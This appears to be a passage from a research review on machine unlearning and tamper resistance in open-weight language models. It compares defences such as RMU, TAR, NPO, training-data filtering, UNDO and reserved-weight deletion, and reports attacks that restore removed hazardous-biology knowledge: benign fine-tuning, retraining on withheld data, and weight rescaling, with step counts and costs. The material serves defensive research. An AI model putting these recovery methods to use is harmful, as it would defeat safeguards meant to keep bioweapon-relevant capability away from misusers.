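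For activations, a common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). It records how similar the activations for each pair of prompts are in one model, does the same in the other model, and compares the two patterns. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with one row per prompt and the average row subtracted, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_X K_Y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_X^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(K_Y^2)}}, \qquad K_X = XX^\top,\quad K_Y = YY^\top.$$

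Suppose a single neuron gives $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ on four prompts. A second model that gives $(2, 2, -2, -2)$ has a CKA of 1 with the first, because it groups the prompts in the same way. A model that gives $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ has a CKA of 0 with the first. Because CKA subtracts the average activation, it does not detect the kind of change RMU makes. If a defence adds the same vector to a layer's activations on every hazardous prompt, the CKA between the original and changed activations on those prompts stays at 1, although the later layers can no longer use the changed activations.

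### Recovery from text that contains no answers

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) avoided reteaching the answers by fine-tuning models on related text that didn't contain them. They call this benign relearning. They made Phi-1.5 unlearn ten of the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark, then fine-tuned it on questions about those authors that didn't mention certain books. The model began naming those books again. A Llama-2-7B model that had unlearned Harry Potter recovered the name "Hermione Granger" after fine-tuning on passages that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger". Both attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often the longer the unlearning had run. Hu and colleagues used low-rank fine-tuning, so these models probably regained the answers without returning to their original weights.

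They expected texts on related subjects to matter most, and a later benchmark seemed to confirm this. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that the benchmark had given the more closely related texts more training steps. When they equalised the steps and took each run's best result, most of the difference disappeared. For Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as descriptions of the characters did.

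They then compared fine-tuning on questions that shared the target questions' subject with fine-tuning on questions that shared their sentence form. The target questions, from TOFU, asked for an author's full name. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded nearly the same as the target questions. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the similarly worded questions quickly restored the names at one stage where the questions about the same authors restored nothing. The similarly worded questions also produced gradients, and therefore weight updates, much closer to those from training on the forgotten names.

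This suggests that the unlearning had largely blocked a way of answering, as in the three-weight network with the blocked lookup. Training the model to give anyone's full name unblocked it for the forgotten authors too. Yoon and colleagues propose rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning, and report that this suppresses benign relearning. However, a defence that only blocked each wording separately would do the same.

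In 2026, a participant in an AI safety course fine-tuned six defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems. Each version had unlearned hazardous biology, so the new subject was much further from the removed one. The undefended model scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions.

| Defence | WMDP biology before | After mathematics | Share of loss recovered | MMLU before | After |
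|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 92% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 61% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 59% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 48% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 37% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 14% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

ILU is an addition meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning, and IDK-AP trains a model to say "I don't know". Mathematics problems contain no virology, so the RMU model must have kept most of what it needed to answer the questions. The gradient difference result is hard to interpret because that model recovered its general ability to answer questions, going from chance on MMLU before the training to 54.7% after it.

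Multiple-choice scores can overstate even the return of behaviour. The participant ablated directions in the same models, then had them explain a sample of the answers that had changed. Only 40% of the RMU model's explanations and 47% of the RMU-with-ILU model's gave sound reasons for the correct answer. The rest contradicted the chosen option or didn't support it. For questions that the models had answered correctly both before and after ablation, the figures were 63% and 60%, so some of the incoherence was already there. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern. The two NPO models wrote incoherent text in response to every question, so their higher scores are poor evidence that they regained anything useful.

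### How far did unlearning move the weights?

None of these experiments shows what happened to the weights. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied this in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025) using image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. They trained a network on 50,000 labelled pictures in ten classes, then used a range of methods to make it forget 500 of them. They chose unusual pictures, such as aeroplanes that look little like other aeroplanes, because any competent network can classify a typical aeroplane even without having seen that picture. A network retrained without those 500 pictures classified slightly fewer than half of them correctly.

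After unlearning, several methods matched the retrained network's accuracy of around 50% on the forgotten pictures. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned every network on the retained pictures alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures jumped to nearly 100% with SCRUB, random relabelling and an adapted form of representation rerouting. It stayed at about 50% for the retrained network, so the jump didn't come from the retained pictures alone. A standard test of whether particular pictures had been in the training data would have missed the problem, since it scored 51.6% on the SCRUB network and guessing scores 50%.

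Recovery was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retained pictures with test images, which were new pictures of the same kind. The network had learned the forgotten and retained pictures together, so training on the retained ones may have moved it back towards its earlier state.

Next, they measured how far each method had moved the weights from the original. Methods that had moved them only a little were the easiest to reverse. Retraining from scratch, which fully resists recovery, produced a network with a barrier between it and the original. So did the older methods that partly resisted recovery, but SCRUB did not. Distance predicted resistance more reliably than barriers did. These measurements describe the networks before the fine-tuning attack, and Siddiqui and colleagues don't report whether the attack moved the weights back towards the original. Their study therefore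 links the return of behaviour to how far the defence moved the weights, but doesn't show whether the weights return too.

They built three defences on this finding. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then trains the network on the retained pictures. Weight Dist Reg directly rewards distance from the original weights. CBFT tries to raise a barrier between the original and the unlearned network by increasing the loss halfway between them. It created the largest barriers, but it moved the weights less than the other two methods did and resisted recovery less on the main dataset. The table shows results for a set of larger images.

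| Network | Forgotten pictures, after unlearning | After training on retained pictures | Test accuracy after that training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 67.5% | 63.5% | 86.4% |
| SCRUB | 85.7% | 93.4% | 86.5% |
| Weight Distortion | 74.0% | 78.9% | 84.7% |
| Weight Dist Reg | 84.4% | 73.9% | 84.3% |

The new defences ended up closer to the retrained network than SCRUB did, but they didn't match it. They also lost some general accuracy, and the most resistant methods had the lowest test accuracy across the experiments. Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable when applied to a larger network with the same settings.

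Weight Distortion probably resists relearning because noise damages whatever the network has stored and training on the retained pictures then repairs only what those pictures support, rather than because the weights end up far from where they started. Swapping two neurons in a network, together with all their connections, also moves the weights, but the network still computes exactly what it did before. In effect, Weight Distortion is a partial retraining from scratch. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a similar process that repeatedly blends a model's weights with new random ones. With enough rounds, nothing of the original remains. For a large language model, the repair could require much of the original training data, which makes the approach expensive.

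Rounding the weights reversed much of the unlearning in a Llama language model but recovered nothing in these classifiers. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect this is because unlearning changes each weight less in a large model.

### The line from the original to the unlearned model

In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) applied the straight-line measure to language models and five unlearning methods, including RMU and NPO. They mixed the original and unlearned models' weights in varying proportions and tested each mixture. Along much of the line, the mixtures behaved like the original model, and strong forgetting appeared only near particular points. Word-for-word recall of the forgotten text faded before knowledge of its content did.

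An attack might therefore need to undo only part of the weight change. Suppose forgetting sets in over the last 30% of the line. In the two-weight example, the defence moved the model a distance of 5, so an attack that went straight back would restore the behaviour after moving 1.5, while the model was still 3.5 from the original. Fine-tuning doesn't have to follow that line, but the result makes it less surprising that a small amount of training restores so much.

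Cheng and Amiri also drew lines between unlearned models and models retrained without the forgotten data. On the TOFU benchmark, only NPO gave a smooth line. With the other methods, the unlearned and retrained models could be about equally useful, but forgetting changed abruptly between them. In the image experiments, there was no barrier between the SCRUB model and the original. These results suggest that most unlearning finds a different solution from retraining, often one near the original model.

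Models along a smooth line can still differ in some respects. Along the line between two RMU models that differed only in their random seeds, scores on the forgotten and retained material stayed much the same, but a measure of whether an outsider could tell that the forgotten text had been in the training data swung between −100 and +100, almost its full range.

As a defence, Cheng and Amiri averaged the weights of five NPO models, two trained separately and three taken from a low-loss curve between them. When they fine-tuned the averaged model on ordinary Wikipedia text, its forgetting lasted longer than a single NPO model's. They attribute this to a flatter loss around the averaged model. The result fits poorly with the idea that distance from the original model alone provides resistance, because averaging models that lie in different directions from the original tends to produce a model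 closer to it. But the curve could bend away from the original, so someone would need to measure the distances to check.

### Forgetting that reverses and forgetting that doesn't

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) examines activations. It classifies forgetting by whether the model also loses the abilities it was meant to keep (catastrophic forgetting) and whether limited fine-tuning restores the forgotten ones (reversible forgetting). A good defence would cause forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

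Alongside CKA, they use mean PCA distance. At each layer, they find the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most, then measure how far the average activation has moved in that plane. They average the result over layers. Unlike CKA, this can detect a constant vector added to the activations, if the vector has a component in the plane.

Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost some accuracy on the forget set of scientific abstracts and computer code after one light round of unlearning, but its CKA with the original stayed near 1 at every layer. Fine-tuning restored most of the lost accuracy. In a harder test, Xu and colleagues applied 100 unlearning requests in a row by gradient ascent, varying the size of the training steps, and then fine-tuned the model on the forget set. The original model's accuracy was 78.9%.

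| Size of unlearning steps | Accuracy after unlearning | After fine-tuning | PCA distance after unlearning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| Medium | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| Large | 0.05% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

With small and medium steps, the model seemed ruined, but its accuracy and activations came back. With large steps, neither did, and the model also lost the abilities it was meant to keep. Xu and colleagues explain that a small change near the output can wreck accuracy while leaving the earlier layers intact, whereas large changes in many layers compound. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* similarly finds that other unlearned models seemed to forget mainly because of a mismatch between the last layer's features and the classifier that reads them.

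Training on the forget set could have retaught the model its contents, so they also tried other data on a collapsed model whose accuracy was zero. An equal amount of unrelated text raised accuracy on the forget set to 65.7%, and text from the retain set raised it to 75.9%. The PCA distance fell from 31.7 to 9.1 with the unrelated text and to 7.5 with the retain set. Some of that accuracy probably reflects general skill at predicting text, which a model that had never seen these abstracts and programs would also have. A model retrained without the forget set would have been the right baseline, but they didn't test one. Rounding the weights, rewording the prompts and adding examples to the prompts all left accuracy at about zero, so the knowledge may still be there when such light interventions fail to recover it.

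Fine-tuning a model defended with RMU can restore its behaviour more fully than its activations. In the strongest of three settings, RMU lowered accuracy on the forget set to 2.3%, and fine-tuning raised it to 45.5%, recovering 56% of the loss. The PCA distance between the model's activations and the original's fell only from 40.3 to 33.4, or 17%. In the two milder settings, fine-tuning restored both accuracy and activations almost completely.

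Xu and colleagues conclude that a large PCA distance predicts that recovery will fail. Their results support this within a single model and method, but not across models and methods. Qwen3-14B recovered fully from a distance of 40.4, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed to recover from 33.9. When NPO was used for unlearning on the same Llama model, the distance was just 1.3, yet fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 20.6% to 43.6%, so an auditor relying on a distance threshold would have wrongly expected the model to recover.

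One method came close to the good combination. It chooses which weights to change by their influence on the forget set. On Yi-6B, it cut accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the retain set also fell substantially, from 65.5% to 51.4%, and the fine-tuning data in this test excluded the forget set. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance. They call the Yi-6B result "seemingly irreversible", and the qualification is fair because another kind of training might still restore performance.

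### Fast suppression, slow drift

If light unlearning only suppresses answers, longer training might eventually erase the knowledge behind them. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* tested this with transformers trained on artificial sequences in which every symbol can expand in several interchangeable ways. Fine-tuning used only half of these expansions but did not penalise the other half.

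The omitted expansions soon fell from about half of those the models produced to nearly none. But the models could still interpret an omitted expansion that appeared earlier in a text and use it to predict what came next. Replacing a kept expansion with an omitted one of the same meaning barely changed the activations. The activations for the two began to differ only after orders of magnitude more training, and the models then lost the ability to interpret the omitted ones.

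The two processes depend differently on the size of the training steps. Suppressing an expansion moves the weights in a consistent direction, so after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ they have moved about $\eta t$, and covering a distance $d$ takes $d/\eta$ steps. The slower, deeper loss comes from random noise in the updates, which partly cancels out, so the weights move only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ and covering the same distance takes $(d/\eta)^2$ steps. Halving the step size therefore doubles the time to suppression but quadruples the time to the deeper loss, which matches the experiments. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, made the deeper loss happen sooner. A penalty for moving away from the original weights delayed or prevented it.

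Siddiqui and colleagues' image results fit this account. One of the older methods they tested only trains the network on the retained pictures, with weight decay. Longer training removed more of what the network had learned about the forgotten pictures, but the fine-tuning attack still recovered some of it. After 30 passes through the data, the network got 78% of the forgotten pictures right, and the attack raised that to 94%. After 100 passes, the figures were 42% and 66%.

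Unlearning methods usually train briefly, with a loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the retain set. If the same dynamics apply to them, this training would suppress knowledge quickly but leave little time for its slower erosion. The study found a similar gap between suppression and erosion in a transformer trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one, but it didn't test unlearning methods. Noise that erodes forgotten knowledge can also erode useful knowledge.

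### What is missing for TAR and RepNoise

Researchers have repeatedly measured whether behaviour returns in TAR and RepNoise models. They have much less information about activations and weights.

| Measurement | RMU | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour after fine-tuning | measured | measured | measured |
| Activations after fine-tuning | PCA distance | harmfulness probe, text probabilities by layer | none known |
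| Distance between original and defended weights | measured on invented biographies | only the distance to an attacked model | none known |
| Angle between the attack and the way back | none known | none known | none known |
| Loss along the line to the original | measured | none known | none known |

The activation measurements for RepNoise conflict on whether an attack brings the original model back. The text probabilities suggest that a successful attack undoes the defence's effect on the layers, but the harmfulness probe, run on an earlier version of the defence, showed no such reversal. The published weight distances aren't measured from the original model, so they can't show whether an attack restores the original weights.

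Siddiqui and colleagues also tested TAR behaviourally, by adapting it to image classifiers and applying it on top of three unlearning methods. TAR made none of them more resistant, whereas Weight Dist Reg substantially strengthened two. The result may not carry over to language models, where TAR did resist many attacks. They didn't report weight distances for TAR.

Filling these gaps would take little work, because developers have released both the original and the defended models. The most useful place to start is Qi and colleagues' attack on TAR, in which training on biology text from the retain set restored most of the model's WMDP accuracy. The weight change from that attack can be compared with the change that would turn the defended model back into the original. If the cosine similarity between them were well above zero, the attack would be reversing part of what TAR did. A value near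 zero would suggest that the attack restored accuracy through other weight changes, without undoing TAR's.

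## Does a model that never held the information resist better?

Every defence described so far starts with a model that has already learned the hazardous material, so the knowledge may still be there when a tester fails to recover it. Filtering that material out of the training data removes this doubt, although the model may still infer some of the facts from the documents that remain. Filtered models are the closest researchers have to models without the knowledge, and attacks on them measure how much resistance comes from lacking the knowledge alone.

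Siddiqui and colleagues retrained an image classifier from scratch without some of the pictures. Its accuracy on those pictures stayed at about 50% under attack, but the attacker didn't have them either. Someone trying to restore a language model's knowledge of hazardous biology will usually have some text about it.

### Filtering a 6.9-billion-parameter model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch that differed only in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, with a higher share of scientific text in the last 50 billion. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, the researchers used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on hazardous biology, then flagged every document that contained at least two of them.

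The strong filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the first stage of training and 9.4% of the second. The weak filter did the same in the first stage, but in the second it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which returned nearly half of them to the training data. Both filters removed a lot of harmless text. In one test, the list of terms caught 98% of the papers it was meant to catch, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were on the target topics. General ability hardly fell, with the unfiltered model scoring 45.7% on MMLU and the weakly filtered one 44.7%.

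Their scores on the WMDP biology questions give an estimate of something that earlier experiments lacked, the score of a model that knows little or nothing about the material:

| Model | All questions | Questions with giveaway options | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The 405 giveaway questions are those that three other language models all answered correctly from the four options alone. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the full benchmark. When O'Brien and colleagues scored each answer separately, so that the models couldn't compare options, the filtered models fell to chance. Most of their multiple-choice score above 25% therefore probably comes from clues in the options.

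A model that never held the information can therefore score about 40% on this benchmark. RMU left Zephyr-7B at 31.2%, and TAR left Llama 3 8B at 28.1%. These are different models, so the comparison is rough, but scores this low suggest that the defences also stopped the models from using clues that a model without the information could still use.

The filters might also have removed practice with multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents that had passed the filter. Each gained about two points on the harder WMDP questions, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap.

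### Ten thousand steps of retraining

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on papers about hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the unfiltered model with existing defences added after training. Those defences were representation rerouting, alone or combined with extra training against disturbed activations.

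Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the rerouting but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This is better evidence of what the models contain than the longer attack is. Harmless training can restore abilities in RMU, RepNoise and TAR models because those abilities are still in the weights, but the filtered models apparently had none to restore.

One intervention did raise the filtered models' multiple-choice scores. The researchers used 32 questions to optimise a disturbance to the models' activations, then tested it on other questions. The disturbance didn't help when the models had to judge each answer separately, so the researchers suspect it taught the models a general way of handling multiple-choice questions. If they are right, this is another apparent recovery that restored no knowledge.

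To test filtering against information supplied in the prompt, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models with representation rerouting did badly even with the abstract, because that defence disrupts the processing of hazardous text whatever its source. Combining the two defences protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

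Filtering also doesn't seem to work for general habits. The researchers tested 1.7-billion-parameter chat models built by another group, including one trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into harmful compliance, and it was easier to steer into harmful behavior with examples in the prompt. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but not for behaviors that a model can pick up almost anywhere.

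The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps takes little computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of the full fine-tuning runs would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be harder to get than computing, since the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce.

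### Giving back the missing data

Maiwald and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker has exactly the data that the developer withheld. They trained protein language models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models learn to predict missing amino acids in a protein, much as a text model predicts words. Leaving all viral proteins out of the training data for some of the models made them worse at predicting viral proteins and, at the two largest sizes, worse at predicting the effects of mutations in those proteins. Performance on other proteins stayed almost the same.

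Further training on the withheld sequences removed the deficit at every model size. This training used at most 1.4 billion tokens, compared with 315 billion in the original training, and even the largest model cost less than about $80 to restore. The restored models got slightly worse on non-viral proteins.

To see whether any difference remained, the researchers gave three of the 3-billion-parameter models the same further training on laboratory measurements of mutations. The unfiltered model had seen viral proteins from the start, the filtered model had never seen them, and the restored model had seen them only in later training. The researchers scored the models by rank correlation, where 1 means that a model puts the mutations in exactly the right order. The restored model finished within 0.001 of the unfiltered one on viral proteins and within 0.005 on other proteins, and its scores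 stayed close throughout the training. The filtered model finished 0.063 behind on viral proteins. In this test, having once lacked the data made almost no lasting difference to performance, but the researchers trained only one model of each kind and did not compare the models' weights or activations.

The rest of a filtered model's training prepares it to learn what was left out. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models on chess games but ignored the models' errors whenever a player was in check, so the models saw replies to check without being trained to produce them. Once those errors were counted, the models learned to escape check with less than 1% of the tokens that an untrained model needed, or 3% to 8% including a short warm-up during which the errors were still ignored.

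As a control, they scrambled the labels of the moves, which produced an arbitrary rule about as hard to learn from scratch as the real one. The part-trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the real one, so these models had a head start on escaping check in particular. Other models that never saw a game containing a check still ranked the human player's reply first among the legal replies almost as often as fully trained models did.

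Marosi and Antal also took models that had learned to handle check, removed the skill by unlearning or by withdrawing the practice, and compared them with models that had never practised it. The latter needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the same level. When training resumed with errors in check still ignored, models that had unlearned the skill by gradient ascent recovered most of it within 12 steps, while models that had never had it barely changed.

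So a model that never held the information resists better than one that had it removed, but how long an attack should run depends on how much training the model has already had. The 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used were about 0.055% of what their models had read. Marosi and Antal took a 7-billion-parameter model trained with 97% of the text on the Rust programming language filtered out, and trained it further on up to 13% as many tokens as the original training used. Most of the lost ability to write working Rust came back.

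The two studies seem to disagree about scale. Larger protein models were harder to restore, while the chess and text models needed less data as they improved. Much of this difference comes from the targets the studies used. Maiwald and colleagues asked each filtered model to catch up with an unfiltered one of the same size, so larger models had to reach a higher level of performance. Marosi and Antal mostly asked models to reach a fixed level. The fixed level is more relevant to misuse if a task becomes dangerous once a model can do it well enough.

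### Absence without a second full training run

Developers who have already trained a model would like it to be as resistant as a model trained on filtered data, without retraining from scratch. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began by showing why copying a filtered model's behaviour isn't enough. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs on both languages were practically the same as the English model's. They also trained a student with random starting weights to match the English model's outputs. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation.

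All three models now behaved alike, but when the researchers trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the other two. The fresh student learned it about as slowly as the model that had never seen Korean. The same happened when the removed skills were multiplication and division. The models' outputs matched before this training, so the difference must lie in their starting weights.

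A developer can distill from an unlearned model instead of a filtered one. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a new student model. The student acquired the teacher's English and its failure at Korean, but not the Korean hidden in the teacher's weights. It resisted relearning much better than the teacher did, in some cases almost as well as a filtered model.

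To save computing, they also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights instead of replacing them:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the student keeps 40% of each old weight. Distillation then repairs the damage using the unlearned model's outputs. Higher values of $\alpha$ gave more resistance and took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the method, called UNDO, matched the resistance of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

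Results were less clear on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. With $\alpha = 0.25$, UNDO slowed relearning of the WMDP material but lowered the MMLU score by 4.9 points on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute UNDO's results to the short repair, which used text amounting to only 0.015% of the model's original training data.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead let the model learn the unwanted subject but set aside a small part of the network to hold it. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only those weights. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the model learned to work without it. Training on the remaining articles could change all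 the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

The method is meant to handle biology text that the labels miss. With filtering, the whole model can learn from such text. With this method, the reserved part of the network already handles biology, so it tends to absorb the unlabelled text too. In a smaller test with English and Spanish stories, the rest of the network learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000.

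The researchers then fine-tuned the Wikipedia models on biology until they predicted it as well as an unfiltered model:

| Defence | Fine-tuning steps needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Filtering out biology | 325 |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 350 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 |

Deletion did as well as the strictest filter and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Part of its resistance may come from the model being slightly weaker, since it predicted general text a little worse than the filtered models. All of these models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP.

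### Absence is not the upper limit

If resistance came only from removing knowledge, no defence could do better than perfect filtering. Casper and colleagues suggested that tamper-resistant training might work better during a model's original training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried a simple form of this. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, but every 50 steps they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text each 1-billion-parameter model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

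| Defence | Tokens needed | Compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Filtering single words and phrases | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The suppressed model was exposed to more medical text than the filtered one, yet it took longer to catch up. The difference grew with model size, from 3 times as long in the smallest model to 20 times as long in the largest.

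The result also depends heavily on the measure. The filtered model caught up at predicting medical text after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel and too little to teach it much medicine. Such prediction depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can learn quickly. On medical questions, the suppressed model scored lower than the filtered one throughout the longer attack, but by the end it was no better protected than the model with words and phrases filtered out.

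### Same outputs, same information, different speed

How fast a model learns evidently depends on more than what it knows. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, whose lead author, Domenic Rosati, also led the work on RepNoise, shows that there are always ways to change a model's speed of learning without changing the information it contains. The absence of information about a subject therefore can't guarantee that a model will take at least a certain number of steps to learn it, because the guarantee would have to hold for every model without that information.

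Take a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, whose output is $f = ab$. An attacker trains it by gradient descent on a loss $\mathcal{L}$. The slope of the loss is $b\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial f$ for $a$ and $a\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial f$ for $b$, so a small step of size $\eta$ changes the output by about

$$\Delta f \approx -\eta\,(a^2 + b^2)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f}.$$

With $a = b = 1$, the output is 1 and the factor in brackets is 2. With $a = 4$ and $b = 1/4$, the output is still 1, but the factor is about 16. If the attacker wants an output of 2 and uses the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(f-2)^2$ with $\eta = 0.01$, the first step moves the first model's output to 1.02 and the second's to 1.16. The second model learns about eight times as fast, although the two contain the same information by any definition based on mutual information, since they give the same answers and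 anyone can convert one into the other.

The same trick works on transformers. An attention head computes how much one position draws on another by multiplying a query vector from the first by a key vector from the second. Multiplying all the query weights by a constant and dividing all the key weights by the same constant leaves every product, and therefore every output, unchanged. This rescaling takes one pass over the weights and needs no data.

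A guarantee has to allow for the fastest version of a model that an attacker can reach this way. That might still be slow, so the paper adds an example in which it isn't. The input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, the right answer is $X$ itself, and the model outputs $aX$ with $a = 0$. Its output is always 0, so it carries no information about the answer. Its weight carries none about the harmful data either, because the model never trained on any. Yet the loss for either input is

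$$\tfrac{1}{2}(aX - X)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2,$$

whose slope at $a = 0$ is $-1$. One step of size 1 brings $a$ to 1, and the model is perfect. No guarantee based on zero information alone can therefore promise more than one step.

This case goes further than the three-weight network with the blocked lookup, whose weights still held the answers. Here the weights hold no hidden answers, and the model learns at once because its input already contains the answer in a usable form, much as general chess training had prepared the models to escape check.

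A model can also retain information and still be slow to relearn it. Suppose a weight starts at 0, one harmful example moves it to $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ depending on the answer, and each harmless example afterwards halves it. After ten harmless examples, the weight is about $\pm 0.0005$. The answer can still be read from its sign, but with ordinary training this model would take almost as long to relearn it as a model that never saw the harmful example would take to learn it.

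### Rescaling the filtered model

The paper then applies the query-key rescaling to the strongly filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released. It fine-tunes each version on 1,172 of the WMDP biology questions for 293 steps and tests it on 100 others, repeating every run with three orderings of the data. The steps column gives the median number of steps needed to first reach 60% on the training questions.

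| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions | Steps to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the training questions, rescaling removed the filtered model's disadvantage. Rescaling in the other direction made the unfiltered model slower than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had been trained on all the hazardous documents. The paper's introduction concludes that the published resistance is "simply artifacts of the parameterization", but its later discussion limits the claim to these runs.

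The evidence supports only the narrower claim. The attack used plain gradient descent, for which the effect of rescaling is exact. Many training programs instead adjust the step for each weight. If a program moved $a$ and $b$ by equal amounts, the factor for $f = ab$ would be $a + b$, which rescaling raises only from 2 to 4.25, rather than from 2 to 16. The test also used one step size for every model. In the two-weight example, an attacker could match the faster model by taking steps eight times as large, so ordinary tuning might achieve part of what rescaling did here.

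Training accuracy is a poor measure of recovered knowledge because it covers questions whose answers the attacker supplied. On the held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model remained six points behind the unfiltered one. With only 100 questions, the sampling error on each score is about five points, so the gap may be due to chance.

The filtered model started at about 40% on the full benchmark, and after training on some of the questions, the rescaled version scored 54% on the held-out ones. A model that had read almost none of the relevant documents can't have recovered those facts from its weights. It more likely learned to use clues in the answer options, which are common in this version of the benchmark, or drew on general biology and overlap between questions. Recoveries in unlearned models may include such gains, though Deeb and Roger limited them by removing overlapping questions.

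The attack in *Deep Ignorance* ran for 34 times as many steps. If the filtered model had learned slowly only because of how its weights were scaled, a run that long should have overcome a several-fold slowdown. This supports the original result but doesn't settle the question, because the two attacks used different data and nobody has reported running the longer one on the rescaled model. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* also reports a case where scaling mattered far more. A small language model that had unlearned two news topics took 280 steps to relearn them before rescaling and 25 after, in a single run.

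The 10,000-step result is therefore best read as specific to particular attacks on the weights as released, and a cleverer attacker may need fewer steps. This argument doesn't affect the other finding, that ordinary Wikipedia text restored nothing. Rescaling can speed up learning, but training can't produce an answer that is in neither the weights nor the attacker's data. The model that recovered in one step needed only a single rule, which one example could teach, but an attacker who wants to restore a thousand unrelated facts has to supply all of them.

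How much protection that gives depends on the subject. Maiwald and colleagues point out that most of the relevant protein sequences are public. For hazardous biology in text, O'Brien and colleagues think a good training set could take expert help and tens of thousands of dollars, but nobody has measured how good the set would have to be.

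## What do findings about a model's interior predict about attacks?

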